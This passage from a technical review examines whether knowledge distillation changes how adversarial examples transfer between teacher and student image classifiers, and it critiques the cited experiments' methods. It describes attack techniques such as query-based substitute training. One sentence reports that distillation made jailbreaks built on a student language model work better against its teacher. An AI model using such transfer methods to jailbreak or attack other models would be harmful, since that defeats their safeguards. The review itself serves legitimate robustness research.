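Ojha and colleagues suggest that the two types of network are too different inside. They compared internal representations on 100 photographs, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. When a ResNet-50 taught a ResNet-18, the student's layers became more like the teacher's corresponding layers. When a different transformer, Swin-Tiny, taught the same student, the similarity stayed low everywhere except at the final output, which the student was trained to match. If adversarial examples exploit features in the earlier layers, matching outputs would not be enough to pass on the weakness.

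That explanation fits the results, but it is based on attacks on one transformer–convolutional pair and a similarity measurement on another. The researchers also distilled a large transformer into a smaller one but did not report attacks on that pair. Those attacks would have shown whether the obstacle is transformers themselves or the mismatch between transformer and convolutional designs.

### When soft labels look protective

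Sarfraz and colleagues also tested teachers' adversarial examples on their students, using the transfer rate to measure how similar the two networks were. They reasoned that the more of these examples fool a student, the more similar its decision boundaries and internal features are to its teacher's. However, they suggested that distillation on softened outputs might make a student more robust.

Students trained by attention transfer had by far the highest transfer rates, followed by students trained by Heo and colleagues' method, which adds images near the teacher's boundary. Relational methods, which train the student to reproduce the similarities, distances or angles between the teacher's representations of different images, also gave higher rates than standard distillation. Standard distillation, FitNet and FSP had the lowest rates. FitNet and FSP first match internal features and then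 switch to standard distillation.

The discussion of the results ranks distillation methods without comparing any distilled student with an independent one, so it cannot show that distillation lowered transfer. Such a ranking could mislead. In Ojha and colleagues' table, the soft-label student had the lowest rate of the three distilled students in four of the six pairs with a convolutional teacher. Soft labels would therefore appear to reduce transfer in those four pairs if the table left out the independent students, but the soft-label student's rate was higher than the independent student's in all four.

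Sarfraz and colleagues base their explanation on defensive distillation, which does not fit their experiment well. That defence relies on vanishing gradients, which ordinary distillation should not produce. Even if the student's gradients had vanished, that would not have blocked the attack, because the attack used only the teacher's gradients.

Another problem for this explanation is that Heo and colleagues' method also trains the student on the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 4, yet its students had much higher transfer rates than those from standard distillation. Softened outputs alone therefore don't guarantee low transfer.

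A simpler explanation is that the standard student resembles its teacher less than the attention-transfer student does, and similarity is what the experiment was designed to measure. Standard distillation constrains only the final outputs, so the student can compute them differently from the teacher. Attention transfer makes the student resemble the teacher at three points inside the network, so it should pass on more of the features an attacker exploits. This explanation doesn't require the standard student to be robust.

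Sarfraz and colleagues also tested the adversarial examples built on each distilled student against students trained by the other methods. Students trained with a softened-output loss were harder to fool, which is the best support for the robustness explanation. But examples built on these students also transferred poorly to the others. One would expect low transfer in both directions if the softened-output students simply had different weaknesses from students trained by attention transfer or relational methods. Attacking each student directly would help separate robustness from dissimilarity, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

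### Do the two studies disagree?

The table compares the two set-ups for the students trained on soft labels.

| | Ojha and colleagues | Sarfraz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, repeated on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR |
| Temperature | 4 on ImageNet | 4 |
| Weights in the loss | True labels 0.5 to 1.0, soft labels 0.1 to 0.5 on ImageNet with convolutional teachers | One weight of 0.9, presumably on the soft labels |
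| Attack on the teacher | Iterative FGSM, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| Images counted | Those that fool the teacher after the attack | Those that both networks classify correctly before it |
| Comparison | Independent students | Other distilled students |

Temperature can affect transfer. In a 2025 experiment on CIFAR-10, *Teach Me to Trick* found that attacks built on students were less effective against a third network when the distillation temperature was 5 instead of 1. But the two studies compared here both used a temperature of 4 in their main experiments, so temperature cannot explain their different conclusions. Image size cannot explain them either, because the rise also appeared on CIFAR-100.

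The loss weights differ, but that probably doesn't explain a fall in transfer. If the 0.9 applies to the soft labels, Sarfraz and colleagues trained their students with more weight on the teachers' outputs. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, a higher weight on the teacher generally made the student a closer copy, which should increase transfer.

The attacks and the rules for counting images could change the level of transfer. For instance, a longer attack may fit the teacher more closely and lose some of its effect on other networks. However, each study used the same attack and the same rule for all its students, so these differences between studies don't make a ranking of students evidence that transfer fell.

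The two studies appear to disagree about feature matching because they trained their students differently. Feature matching gave high transfer in several of Ojha and colleagues' pairs, but FitNet, which also matches features, was among the methods with the lowest transfer in Sarfraz and colleagues' study. Ojha and colleagues kept the feature-matching loss throughout training. Sarfraz and colleagues matched features only for the first 100 passes through the data, then trained the student with standard distillation for 200 more, which may have allowed it to drift away from the teacher's features.

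The most important difference between the two sets of measurements is the comparison group. Both can be right, because soft labels can raise transfer above an independent student's level and still raise it less than attention transfer does. Ojha and colleagues' results conflict only with the claim that distillation made the students robust, which was suggested as a cause but not measured.

### How selective the inheritance is

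Research on stolen models provides further evidence, because copying a network by training another on its answers is a form of distillation. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) searched for altered images that would let a model's owner recognise such copies. A copy would give the same wrong answer as the original on these images, while an independently trained network would give some other answer.

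To find these images, they trained 18 copies and 18 independent networks on CIFAR-10, adjusted each image to increase the difference between the two groups, and tested the results on new networks of both kinds. When each pixel could change by at most 0.01, the new copies gave the original's wrong answer 85% of the time and the new independent networks 42%. At a limit of 0.15, the rates rose to 98% and 75%, because larger changes fooled almost every network. On a small version of ImageNet with 100 classes, a copy trained on the original's softened outputs gave the original's wrong answer on 98% of the selected images, compared with 34% to 61% for independent networks.

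These gaps are much larger than in Ojha and colleagues' experiment, but Lukas and colleagues selected their images to produce them. The results show that a student can inherit weaknesses that independent networks mostly lack, but not what share of the examples found by an ordinary attack would exploit those weaknesses.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that transfer depends heavily on the example. Cao and colleagues had proposed identifying copies using adversarial examples very close to the original's boundary. When Lukas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the examples succeeded on 17.6% of attempts against copies and 16.3% against independent networks. An example that barely crosses the teacher's boundary will cross the student's only if the two boundaries are in almost exactly the same place, which was apparently rare. An example that goes well past the teacher's boundary can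 transfer even if the boundaries match only roughly.

Lukas and colleagues also trained some copies on a mixture of the original's answers and true labels, and found that copies trained with more true labels shared fewer of the selected weaknesses. Ordinary distillation usually includes true labels too, which may be one reason the increases in Ojha and colleagues' experiment were modest.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) gives another indication that the teacher's answers leave a lot of the student's behaviour undetermined. The researchers used one network to label the training data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They then trained ten copies on those labels with different sources of randomness and measured how often the copies agreed with each other.

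| Images | Different starting weights and data order | Same starting weights and data order as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| FGSM examples built on the original | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

When two copies disagree, at most one can match the original's answer. So even copies that agree on nearly all test images must often differ from the original on images altered to attack the original. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data reduced the disagreement on adversarial examples, which suggests that part of a student's weakness comes from its own random start. Some disagreement remained because small differences in hardware arithmetic were enough to make the training runs diverge.

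### Attacks built on the student

In the linear example above, sign agreement is the same in both directions, so an attack built on the student would lower the teacher's score by the same $3.92(2p-1)$. Transfer between a real teacher and student may differ by direction, since the teacher may favor the correct class by a larger margin or rely on features that a small student never learned.

*Army of Thieves* (2023) measured student-to-teacher transfer on CIFAR-10 for copies of a 34-layer ResNet. When the copies had a different architecture from the original, between 52% and 60% of the PGD examples transferred to it, and more transferred when the architectures matched. The paper argues that copies of a different design can match the original's accuracy and most of its answers while learning a different decision boundary. It doesn't compare the copies with independent networks, so its results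 don't show how much of the transfer came from the copying.

Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, give a mathematical guarantee that student-to-teacher transfer will eventually succeed. The attacker trains a student on the teacher's probabilities for a set of images, including the target image, and builds an adversarial example on the student. If the example does not fool the teacher in the same way, the attacker adds it to the training set with the teacher's probabilities for it, retrains the student and tries again. Each failed example therefore gives the student more data on how the teacher behaves near the target image.

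The guarantee needs three assumptions:

1. In every round, the student matches each of the teacher's probabilities to within $\varepsilon/4$ on all its training images.
2. There is a limit $\beta$, the same for every round, on how quickly the difference between student and teacher can change near the target image.
3. The attack on the student always succeeds within a fixed distance of the target image.

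The failed examples all lie in the same bounded region. If the process went on forever, some of them would have to come arbitrarily close together. Let $z$ be an earlier example and $z'$ a new one less than $\varepsilon/(4\beta)$ away from it, and let $f$ be the difference between the current student's probabilities and the teacher's. In slightly simplified form, the proof says that

$$\|f(z')\| \;\le\; \|f(z)\| + \beta\,\|z'-z\| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{4}+\frac{\varepsilon}{4} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

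The first term is small because the student has trained on $z$, and the second because $z'$ is nearby. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the student gives the altered image a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for cat. The teacher must then give more than 0.5 for dog and less than 0.4 for cat, so it makes the same mistake.

Smoothness helps the attacker here because, with a smaller $\beta$, what the student has learned at one point holds over a larger area, so the attacker may need fewer rounds.

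The proof has a gap in the choice of $\varepsilon$. The attacker sets $\varepsilon$ before training, but it has to be small compared with the margin by which the student favors the wrong class on the final example, which isn't known in advance. If every attack stopped just past the student's boundary, that margin could be smaller than any $\varepsilon$ the attacker had picked. Requiring each attack to reach a minimum margin would close the gap.

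The guarantee also puts no useful limit on the number of rounds. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and a ball in that many dimensions has room for at least $2^{3072}$ points with no two closer than half its radius. The argument requires the teacher's probabilities, and Lukyanov and colleagues say it would need major changes to apply to a teacher that outputs only its top class.

In their experiments, the attack succeeded far sooner than the theorem requires. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, changing each pixel by at most 0.05. With a small convolutional student, they needed an average of 33 queries to the teacher to find a first adversarial example on CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18 student, they report 530 and 407. The CIFAR-10 figure for ResNet-18 is odd, because the paper lists 600 images in that student's initial training set, and labelling each one should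 have required a query. With only five initial images and five new examples per round, the small student never produced a successful attack.

It isn't clear that the attacks succeeded because the student copied the teacher. The small student started with ten random images, too few to learn much about the teacher in general. On CIFAR-10, 66% of its adversarial examples fooled the teacher in the first round, 68% in the tenth, and 72% in the nineteenth, although its training set had already grown tenfold by the tenth. If transfer depended mainly on how well the student had copied the teacher, the rate would probably have risen more steeply. The teachers were also fairly weak, with accuracies of 82% and 47%, and may have been easy to fool. The paper doesn't test attacks built on an independently trained model of the same design, which would have shown how much distillation contributed.

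*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found in a controlled comparison of language models that distilling a student from a teacher made attacks built on the student more effective against the teacher.

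## Does distillation change transfer to and from other models?

An attacker who has neither the teacher nor the student must build adversarial examples on some other network. A control experiment by Ojha and colleagues suggests that these examples fool students trained with ordinary distillation about as often as independent students. In tests, defensive distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. An attacker can also build examples on a distilled student and use them against outside networks, and distillation seems to increase transfer in this direction.

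### Confident attacks on a defensively distilled network

Carlini and Wagner argued that any successful defence has to stop transfer. Otherwise an attacker can build adversarial examples on an undefended network and use them against the defended one. To test whether defensive distillation stops transfer, they set up their attack to find examples that the source network misclassifies with high confidence.

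In the attack's basic form, the chosen wrong class $t$ only has to catch up with the leading class. The more demanding form has a constant $\kappa$ (kappa), and the attacker tries to lower

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and the $z$ are the source network's logits. This quantity keeps falling until class $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$. At $\kappa=0$, the wrong class is roughly tied with its nearest rival. At $\kappa=20$, the source considers the wrong class at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as probable as any other.

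Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and tried one network's adversarial examples on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%. They repeated the experiment with a second network defensively distilled at $T=100$. The transfer rate reached 100%, but only at $\kappa=40$.

Defensive distillation therefore added some resistance but no real protection, since the attacker can aim for a larger lead. Masked gradients can't explain the added resistance, because the attack uses only the source's gradients. The distilled network's unusually large logits can't explain it either, because $\kappa$ applies to the source's logits, and the attack transfers if the target misclassifies the example by any margin.

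The distilled network's boundary may be farther from the images. That would fit the direct attacks on MNIST, which needed somewhat larger changes to fool the distilled network. Or the boundary may be no farther away but less like the source network's. The experiment compares one pair of networks of each kind, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

Doubling $\kappa$ doesn't necessarily double the change to the image. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 on the source network, and each unit of L2 change reduces that lead by 10. A change of 1 produces a tie, a change of 3 gives $\kappa=20$, and a change of 5 gives $\kappa=40$. In a real network the lead doesn't shift at a constant rate, so $\kappa$ is an even less reliable guide to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner plot transfer against $\kappa$, so their plot doesn't show how much more an attacker has to alter an image to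 fool the distilled network.

### A substitute that learns from the target

The source in that experiment was not trained on its target's outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) studied an attacker who can send images to the target and see only its top class for each. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels and uses it to build adversarial examples, so the target is in effect the substitute's teacher.

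The method worked well on undefended commercial systems. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. With substitutes trained on 800 queries, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google.

Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST networks with defensive distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM examples computed directly on a distilled network mostly failed to fool it, but examples computed on a substitute succeeded at all three temperatures. They plot the success rates without stating them as percentages.

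The 71.25% success rate in the same part of the paper comes from a separate test of adversarial training. In that test, MNIST networks were trained on FGSM examples with a fixed perturbation size and attacked in the same two ways.

| Largest pixel change in training | Largest pixel change in the attack | Success, attack built on the target | Success, attack built on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
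| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker does better with the substitute than with full access to the target, which is a sign of gradient masking. The distilled networks showed it too. Training on larger changes lowered the substitute's success rate to 1.31% and 10.30%, so a defence can make this kind of transfer much harder, although defensive distillation did not.

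Papernot and colleagues suggest that distillation reduces the gradients only near the training images, and that the attacker's substitute model still has useful gradients because it was trained without defensive distillation. The distilled network's large logits don't change which class it predicts, so masking the gradients doesn't affect the labels the attacker collects.

This experiment compares distilled networks only with one another, so it can't show whether distillation lowered the transfer rate a little, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's comparison.

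### Adding a class for suspicious images

Papernot and McDaniel designed their 2017 revision of the defence to deal with both masked gradients and transfer. If $z_j^m(x)$ is the teacher's logit for class $j$ on the $m$-th of its $N$ passes over a training image $x$, with random neurons switched off each time, and $\bar z_j(x)$ is the average over those passes, the teacher's uncertainty is

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \sum_j \big(z_j^m(x)-\bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

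The soft label gives the extra "outlier" class a probability of $\alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty of any image, and gives the rest to the correct class. Papernot and McDaniel used $\alpha=0.9$, so an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for the correct one, while the most uncertain image gets 0.9 and 0.1. This trains the student to reject images that resemble those for which the teacher's uncertainty was high. The student rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered test images.

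The transfer test used attacks built on outside networks with the student's architecture and training data. Some of these networks were undefended, and others had the same defence as the student. The attacks were a one-step gradient attack, JSMA and an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's. Applied directly to an undefended network, they succeeded 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively.

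Attacks built on the outside networks succeeded against the student about as often as attacks built on the student itself, whether or not the outside network had the defence. The student was slightly more likely to put the outside examples in the outlier class. Against the original defence, FGSM worked much better when its examples were built on a substitute than when they were built on the distilled network itself. The similar success rates here therefore suggest that the revised defence has less gradient masking.

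The revised defence seems to reduce transfer when the changes to the images are small, but part of that reduction comes from rejecting images, so it is weak evidence that distillation smooths decision boundaries.

Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary. It covers only MNIST, and they ran the two slower attacks on fewer images. The outside networks shared the student's architecture. This favoured the attacker, because at the settings that worked best, examples from the optimisation attack transferred less well between different architectures. However, the original defence also looked strong until Carlini and Wagner adapted their attacks to it.

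### Attacks built on a student with two teachers

Distillation could help an attacker who crafts adversarial examples on the student and uses them against another model. *Teach Me to Trick* tested this on CIFAR-10 by distilling a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 into smaller ResNet-18 students, then attacking GoogLeNet, a convolutional network not used in the distillation. One kind of student switched teachers every four passes through the training data, and the other learned from both at once.

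The table gives the share of altered test images that GoogLeNet misclassified. The L2 step is FGSM with an L2 limit. The last column gives the time needed to make 10,000 PGD examples.

| Source of the attack | L2 step | FGSM | PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet itself | 80% | 88% | 100% | 176 s |
| ResNet-50 teacher | 69% | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
| DenseNet teacher | 67% | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
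| Both teachers, outputs averaged | 69% | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| Student, alternating teachers | 78% | 86% | 95% | 33 s |
| Student, both teachers at once | 73% | 83% | 93% | 32 s |

With one-step attacks, both students were better sources than either teacher or the two teachers combined. The first student's gradients worked almost as well against GoogLeNet as GoogLeNet's own. With PGD, the students did about as well as the teachers. The students were also much faster, but an undistilled ResNet-18 would be too.

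The changes to the images were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. Many CIFAR-10 experiments limit each pixel to a change of 8. With changes this large, more than 90% of the PGD examples transferred from every source in the table, so the sources are hard to tell apart.

The researchers tried two learning rates, two temperatures and two weights on the true labels, and the table reports the combination that transferred best to GoogLeNet. With the lower learning rate and the other settings unchanged, the PGD rate was 88% for both students, lower than either teacher's. The students' advantage on one-step attacks was more consistent. All eight students trained at a temperature of 1 beat both teachers and the teachers' combination on the L2 step and on FGSM.

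That advantage mostly disappeared at a temperature of 5. Raising the temperature lowered the success rate in all 24 comparisons, which cover three attacks and eight combinations of the other settings. The PGD success rate fell by 1 to 10 points. On FGSM, students trained at the higher temperature had success rates of 75% to 81%, about the same as their teachers.

*Teach Me to Trick* suggests that very soft labels hide information about the teachers' boundaries. Another possible explanation is that the loss formula omits the factor $T^2$, an omission that would give any true labels more influence. But the success rate fell just as consistently for students that learned only from their teachers' outputs, so the omission can't be the whole explanation.

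The researchers also drew the networks' boundaries around one photograph of a cat, in a plane that contained GoogLeNet's gradient direction. Very close to the photograph, the student's boundary was almost the same as GoogLeNet's. Over a wider area, the region the student classified as a cat was small and nearly round, while the teachers' regions were larger and more irregular. A single image is weak evidence, but the student's boundary around this one was simpler than its teachers' and closer to the image.

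### Attacks built on a student with four teachers

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Common knowledge learning for generating transferable adversarial examples*, compared attacks built on distilled students with attacks built on pretrained networks of the same architecture, which that study did not do.

Yang and colleagues observed that two networks can choose the same class for an image but give very different probabilities. The more two networks' outputs differed, the less well adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers therefore trained a student to match four dissimilar teachers, hoping that it would rely on features the teachers had in common. The teachers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and Inception-v3), the transformer Swin-T, and MLPMixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. The student also learned to match the teachers' input gradients,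 which the researchers adjusted when they conflicted with one another.

The attack was a form of iterative FGSM with momentum that could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives average success rates on networks that were not teachers.

| Dataset | Source architecture | Pretrained source | Distilled source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 63.0% | 79.4% |
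| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T | 30.7% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 27.7% | 57.6% |
| TinyImageNet | Swin-T | 12.9% | 34.4% |

The distilled source did better in every row. The success rates for the two CIFAR datasets include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway. On CIFAR-100, the vision transformer ViT-S misclassified 57% of the unaltered images, and the four targets averaged 32%. On TinyImageNet, where the students had only two teachers, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 images that all the targets classified correctly, and distillation at least doubled the success rate.

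Targeted attacks also keep ordinary errors out of the count, because an attack succeeds only if the target model predicts one particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average success rate of targeted attacks made with a ResNet-18 against the unfamiliar networks from 35.9% to 59.5%.

Distillation did not help attacks against every target. On CIFAR-100, attacks built on a pretrained Swin-T fooled ViT-S 73.6% of the time, compared with 68.7% for attacks built on a distilled Swin-T. Both networks are transformers, so a student that also learns from convolutional teachers may lose some of the weaknesses it shares with ViT-S.

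Most of the gains against networks of a different type were large. *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, also used ViT-S as a source model on CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the success rate of adversarial examples from ViT-S from 23.2% to 56.4% against the convolutional network VGG-16, and from 18.8% to 47.3% against DenseNet-121.

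Attacks made using the ResNet-18 student also fooled its Swin-T teacher 82.0% of the time, compared with 46.0% for attacks made using a pretrained ResNet-18. Ojha and colleagues, by contrast, found that a convolutional student inherited almost none of a transformer teacher's weaknesses. However, they tested transfer from teacher to student and gave the soft labels much less weight than the true labels. Yang and colleagues trained their students to match the teachers' outputs directly, with no separate term for the true labels. A difference in architecture may hinder transfer less when the teacher has more influence on the student's training.

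### Distillation or several teachers?

The students that transferred well had learned from more than one teacher, so the gains could come from distillation itself or from combining several networks. Yang and colleagues report comparisons that help separate these two explanations.

The first shows which part of the training mattered. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for attacks built on three versions of ResNet-18. Of the three target models, only Swin-T was one of the teachers.

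| Training of the source | VGG-16 | ViT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no teachers | 73.7% | 37.2% | 46.0% |
| Teachers' outputs only | 86.9% | 59.9% | 78.9% |
| Teachers' outputs and gradients | 87.7% | 62.1% | 82.0% |

More than 90% of the gain on each target remains without gradient matching. Soft labels from several teachers are evidently enough to make a network a much better source. (The pretrained network may have had a different training schedule, which could account for part of the difference.)

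The choice of teachers also affected transfer. Yang and colleagues compared three groups of four teachers: an all-convolutional group, the mixed group and a group they classed as non-convolutional. DenseNet-121 was an unseen target for all three students. Attacks generated on a pretrained ResNet-18 succeeded against it 74.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the student with all-convolutional teachers, 82.8% for the one with non-convolutional teachers and 88.4% for the one with mixed teachers. The mixed group's gain over the pretrained model was nearly twice that of the all-convolutional group. Against Swin-T, the all-convolutional teachers raised the success rate only from 46.0% to 51.1%.

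An attacker can also combine networks without distillation, by averaging their outputs and attacking the average. When Yang and colleagues did this with the four teachers, the attacks succeeded against the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 networks 76.1% of the time on average. Attacks made on just one of the four, the pretrained ResNet-50, succeeded 63.0% of the time, and attacks made on the distilled ResNet-18 succeeded 80.0% of the time. Averaging therefore accounts for 13.1 of the 17.0 percentage points gained over the ResNet-50, without any distillation.

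The student's lead over the averaged teachers depended on the target:

| Target | Four teachers averaged | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.7% | 87.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.1% | 88.4% |
| ConvMixer | 87.8% | 81.7% |
| ViT-S | 59.8% | 62.1% |

The student's biggest lead was on DenseNet-121, which is also a convolutional network. The averaged attack may also have over-optimized against the teachers that were easiest to fool. It fooled Swin-T and MLPMixer almost every time but ResNet-50 only 84.1% of the time, even though the attacker had full access to all of them. The student's clearest practical advantage is speed. Producing the examples took 41 seconds with the student and 1,175 seconds with the four teachers.

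The one-step results in *Teach Me to Trick* are harder to explain by the combination of teachers. Averaging the two teachers gave no better one-step attacks than using ResNet-50 alone, yet the students gave clearly better ones. ResNet-18 might simply be a good source for such attacks, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used a different attack and different targets, a pretrained ResNet-18 was slightly worse than a pretrained ResNet-50.

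Distillation may therefore contribute something of its own, but the evidence is stronger that combining dissimilar networks helps. Neither study includes the obvious test, a student with a single teacher, so their results don't show that an ordinary student, distilled from one larger network, is a better source of transferable adversarial examples than an independent student.

### A method that borrows the name

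Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Inverse Knowledge Distillation*, propose a method that involves no distillation in the usual sense. It has no teacher or student, and it doesn't train or alter any network. The attacker uses an existing source network and adds a term to the quantity that the attack tries to increase:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(x')\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

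Here $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are the source's probabilities for the original and the altered image. The attack makes these outputs less alike, aiming to find changes that depend less on the source's own boundary. Ordinary distillation instead makes the outputs of two different networks more alike.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with five source networks and seven existing attacks, and mostly found small gains. For example, the extra term raised the average transfer rate of iterative FGSM with momentum from 58.6% to 62.5% when the source was a DenseNet-121. The largest gain for any combination of source and attack was 6.8 points, and in one case the rate fell by 0.1 points.

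One of the researchers' own comparisons casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. They also tried cross-entropy in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two have the same gradient here, as they do in the distillation loss, so they should produce the same attack. With a ResNet-50 as the source, however, the average transfer rate across seven attacks was 65.2% with the divergence, 63.4% with cross-entropy, and 63.3% without any extra term. On this source, nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from some difference in how the researchers implemented or ran the two versions.

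## What changes when the student is also trained against attacks?

In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on unaltered images, so nothing directly requires its output to stay stable when an image changes slightly. Robust distillation adds this requirement by attacking the student throughout training, which makes it much more resistant to attacks. Most of the improvement comes from training on the attacks. The teacher contributes less, and its contribution depends heavily on which teacher is used.

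### Attack the student, then teach it

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the standard method. Each training step has two parts:

1. For each training image $x$, PGD searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the current student's loss.
2. The student's weights move so that its output on the altered image comes closer to the teacher's output on the original one.

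With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{student}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, q(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term directly enforces stable outputs. Its target, $p(x)$, doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the student can reduce this term only by producing an output for the altered image close to the teacher's output for the original. The second term involves only the original image, so it doesn't encourage stability. Goldblum and colleagues usually dropped it by setting $\alpha=1$.

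Training against the attack can correct weights that soft labels alone can't, such as those that the earlier linear classifier B gives to its 784 uninformative pixels. Those pixels never vary in natural images, but the attack changes them. Suppose that B is the student and that both it and the teacher give the original image a score of 1. When the attack moves every pixel by 0.1, the first term (at $T=1$) rises from 0 to 1.67, and training can lower it by shrinking the 784 weights. For classifier A, which ignores those pixels, the term is only 0.001. This would hold even if the teacher were B itself, because the teacher scores only the original image.

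### Robust teachers and clean images

Goldblum and colleagues also distilled robust teachers in the ordinary way, on clean images only. The table shows results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network classifies correctly under a 20-step PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images.

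| Student's training | Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | – | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Clean distillation | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Clean distillation | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Clean distillation | Adversarially trained WRN-34-10 | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
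| Clean distillation | TRADES WRN-34-10 | 56.61% | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| Robust distillation | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust distillation | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 44.46% | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| Robust distillation | TRADES WRN-34-10 | 56.61% | 82.63% | 50.42% |

Clean distillation from the robust ResNet-18 preserved most of its robustness, but distillation from a more robust teacher preserved much less. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

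A student seems to inherit robustness only when it copies its teacher closely. The student that fell to 5.46% was eight points more accurate than its teacher on clean images, so it can't have been a close copy. Giving the true labels a weight of 5% cut the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 teacher's student from 38.21% to 9.65%. Changing the temperature from 10 to 100 made little difference.

Robust distillation from an ordinary teacher is the most informative comparison for the smoothing claim, because that teacher has no robustness to pass on. Its student still reached 44.61%, close to the result of adversarial training without a teacher. With the best robust teacher, the student reached 50.42%, 3.5 points above adversarial training.

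In a recent replication of clean distillation, the student kept almost none of the teacher's robustness. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used the same seven-layer network as teacher and student and tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that counts an image as correct only if all four fail. With changes of up to 8/255, the teacher scored 42.48%, the student distilled on clean images 0.52%, and the student trained by robust distillation 41.64%. The stronger attack may account for part of the difference from Goldblum and colleagues' result, but the networks and temperatures also differed.

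### Matching the teacher's gradients

Robust distillation is slow, because every update first requires an attack of several steps. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, proposed a cheaper method called KDIGA, which uses no adversarial examples. It adds a term to the ordinary distillation loss that makes the student's input gradient more similar to the teacher's:

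$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,q(x)) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,p(x))\big\|_2$$

The argument for it relies on local linearity. Suppose the teacher's loss is 0.2 at an image and rises at a rate of 3 in some direction. If the loss follows a straight line, it will be 0.5 after a step of 0.1. A student with the same loss and slope at the image, and an equally straight loss, will also reach 0.5. If either loss bends, the two can separate. Shao and colleagues express this as a bound:

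$$|L_s(x+\delta)-L_t(x+\delta)| \le \gamma_s+\gamma_t+L_s(x)+L_t(x)+|\delta\cdot(g_s-g_t)|$$

Here $L$ is a network's loss, $g$ its input gradient, and $\gamma$ the largest gap between its loss and the straight-line approximation within the permitted changes. The subscripts stand for student and teacher. (The paper writes the last term as the size of the change times a norm of the gradient difference.)

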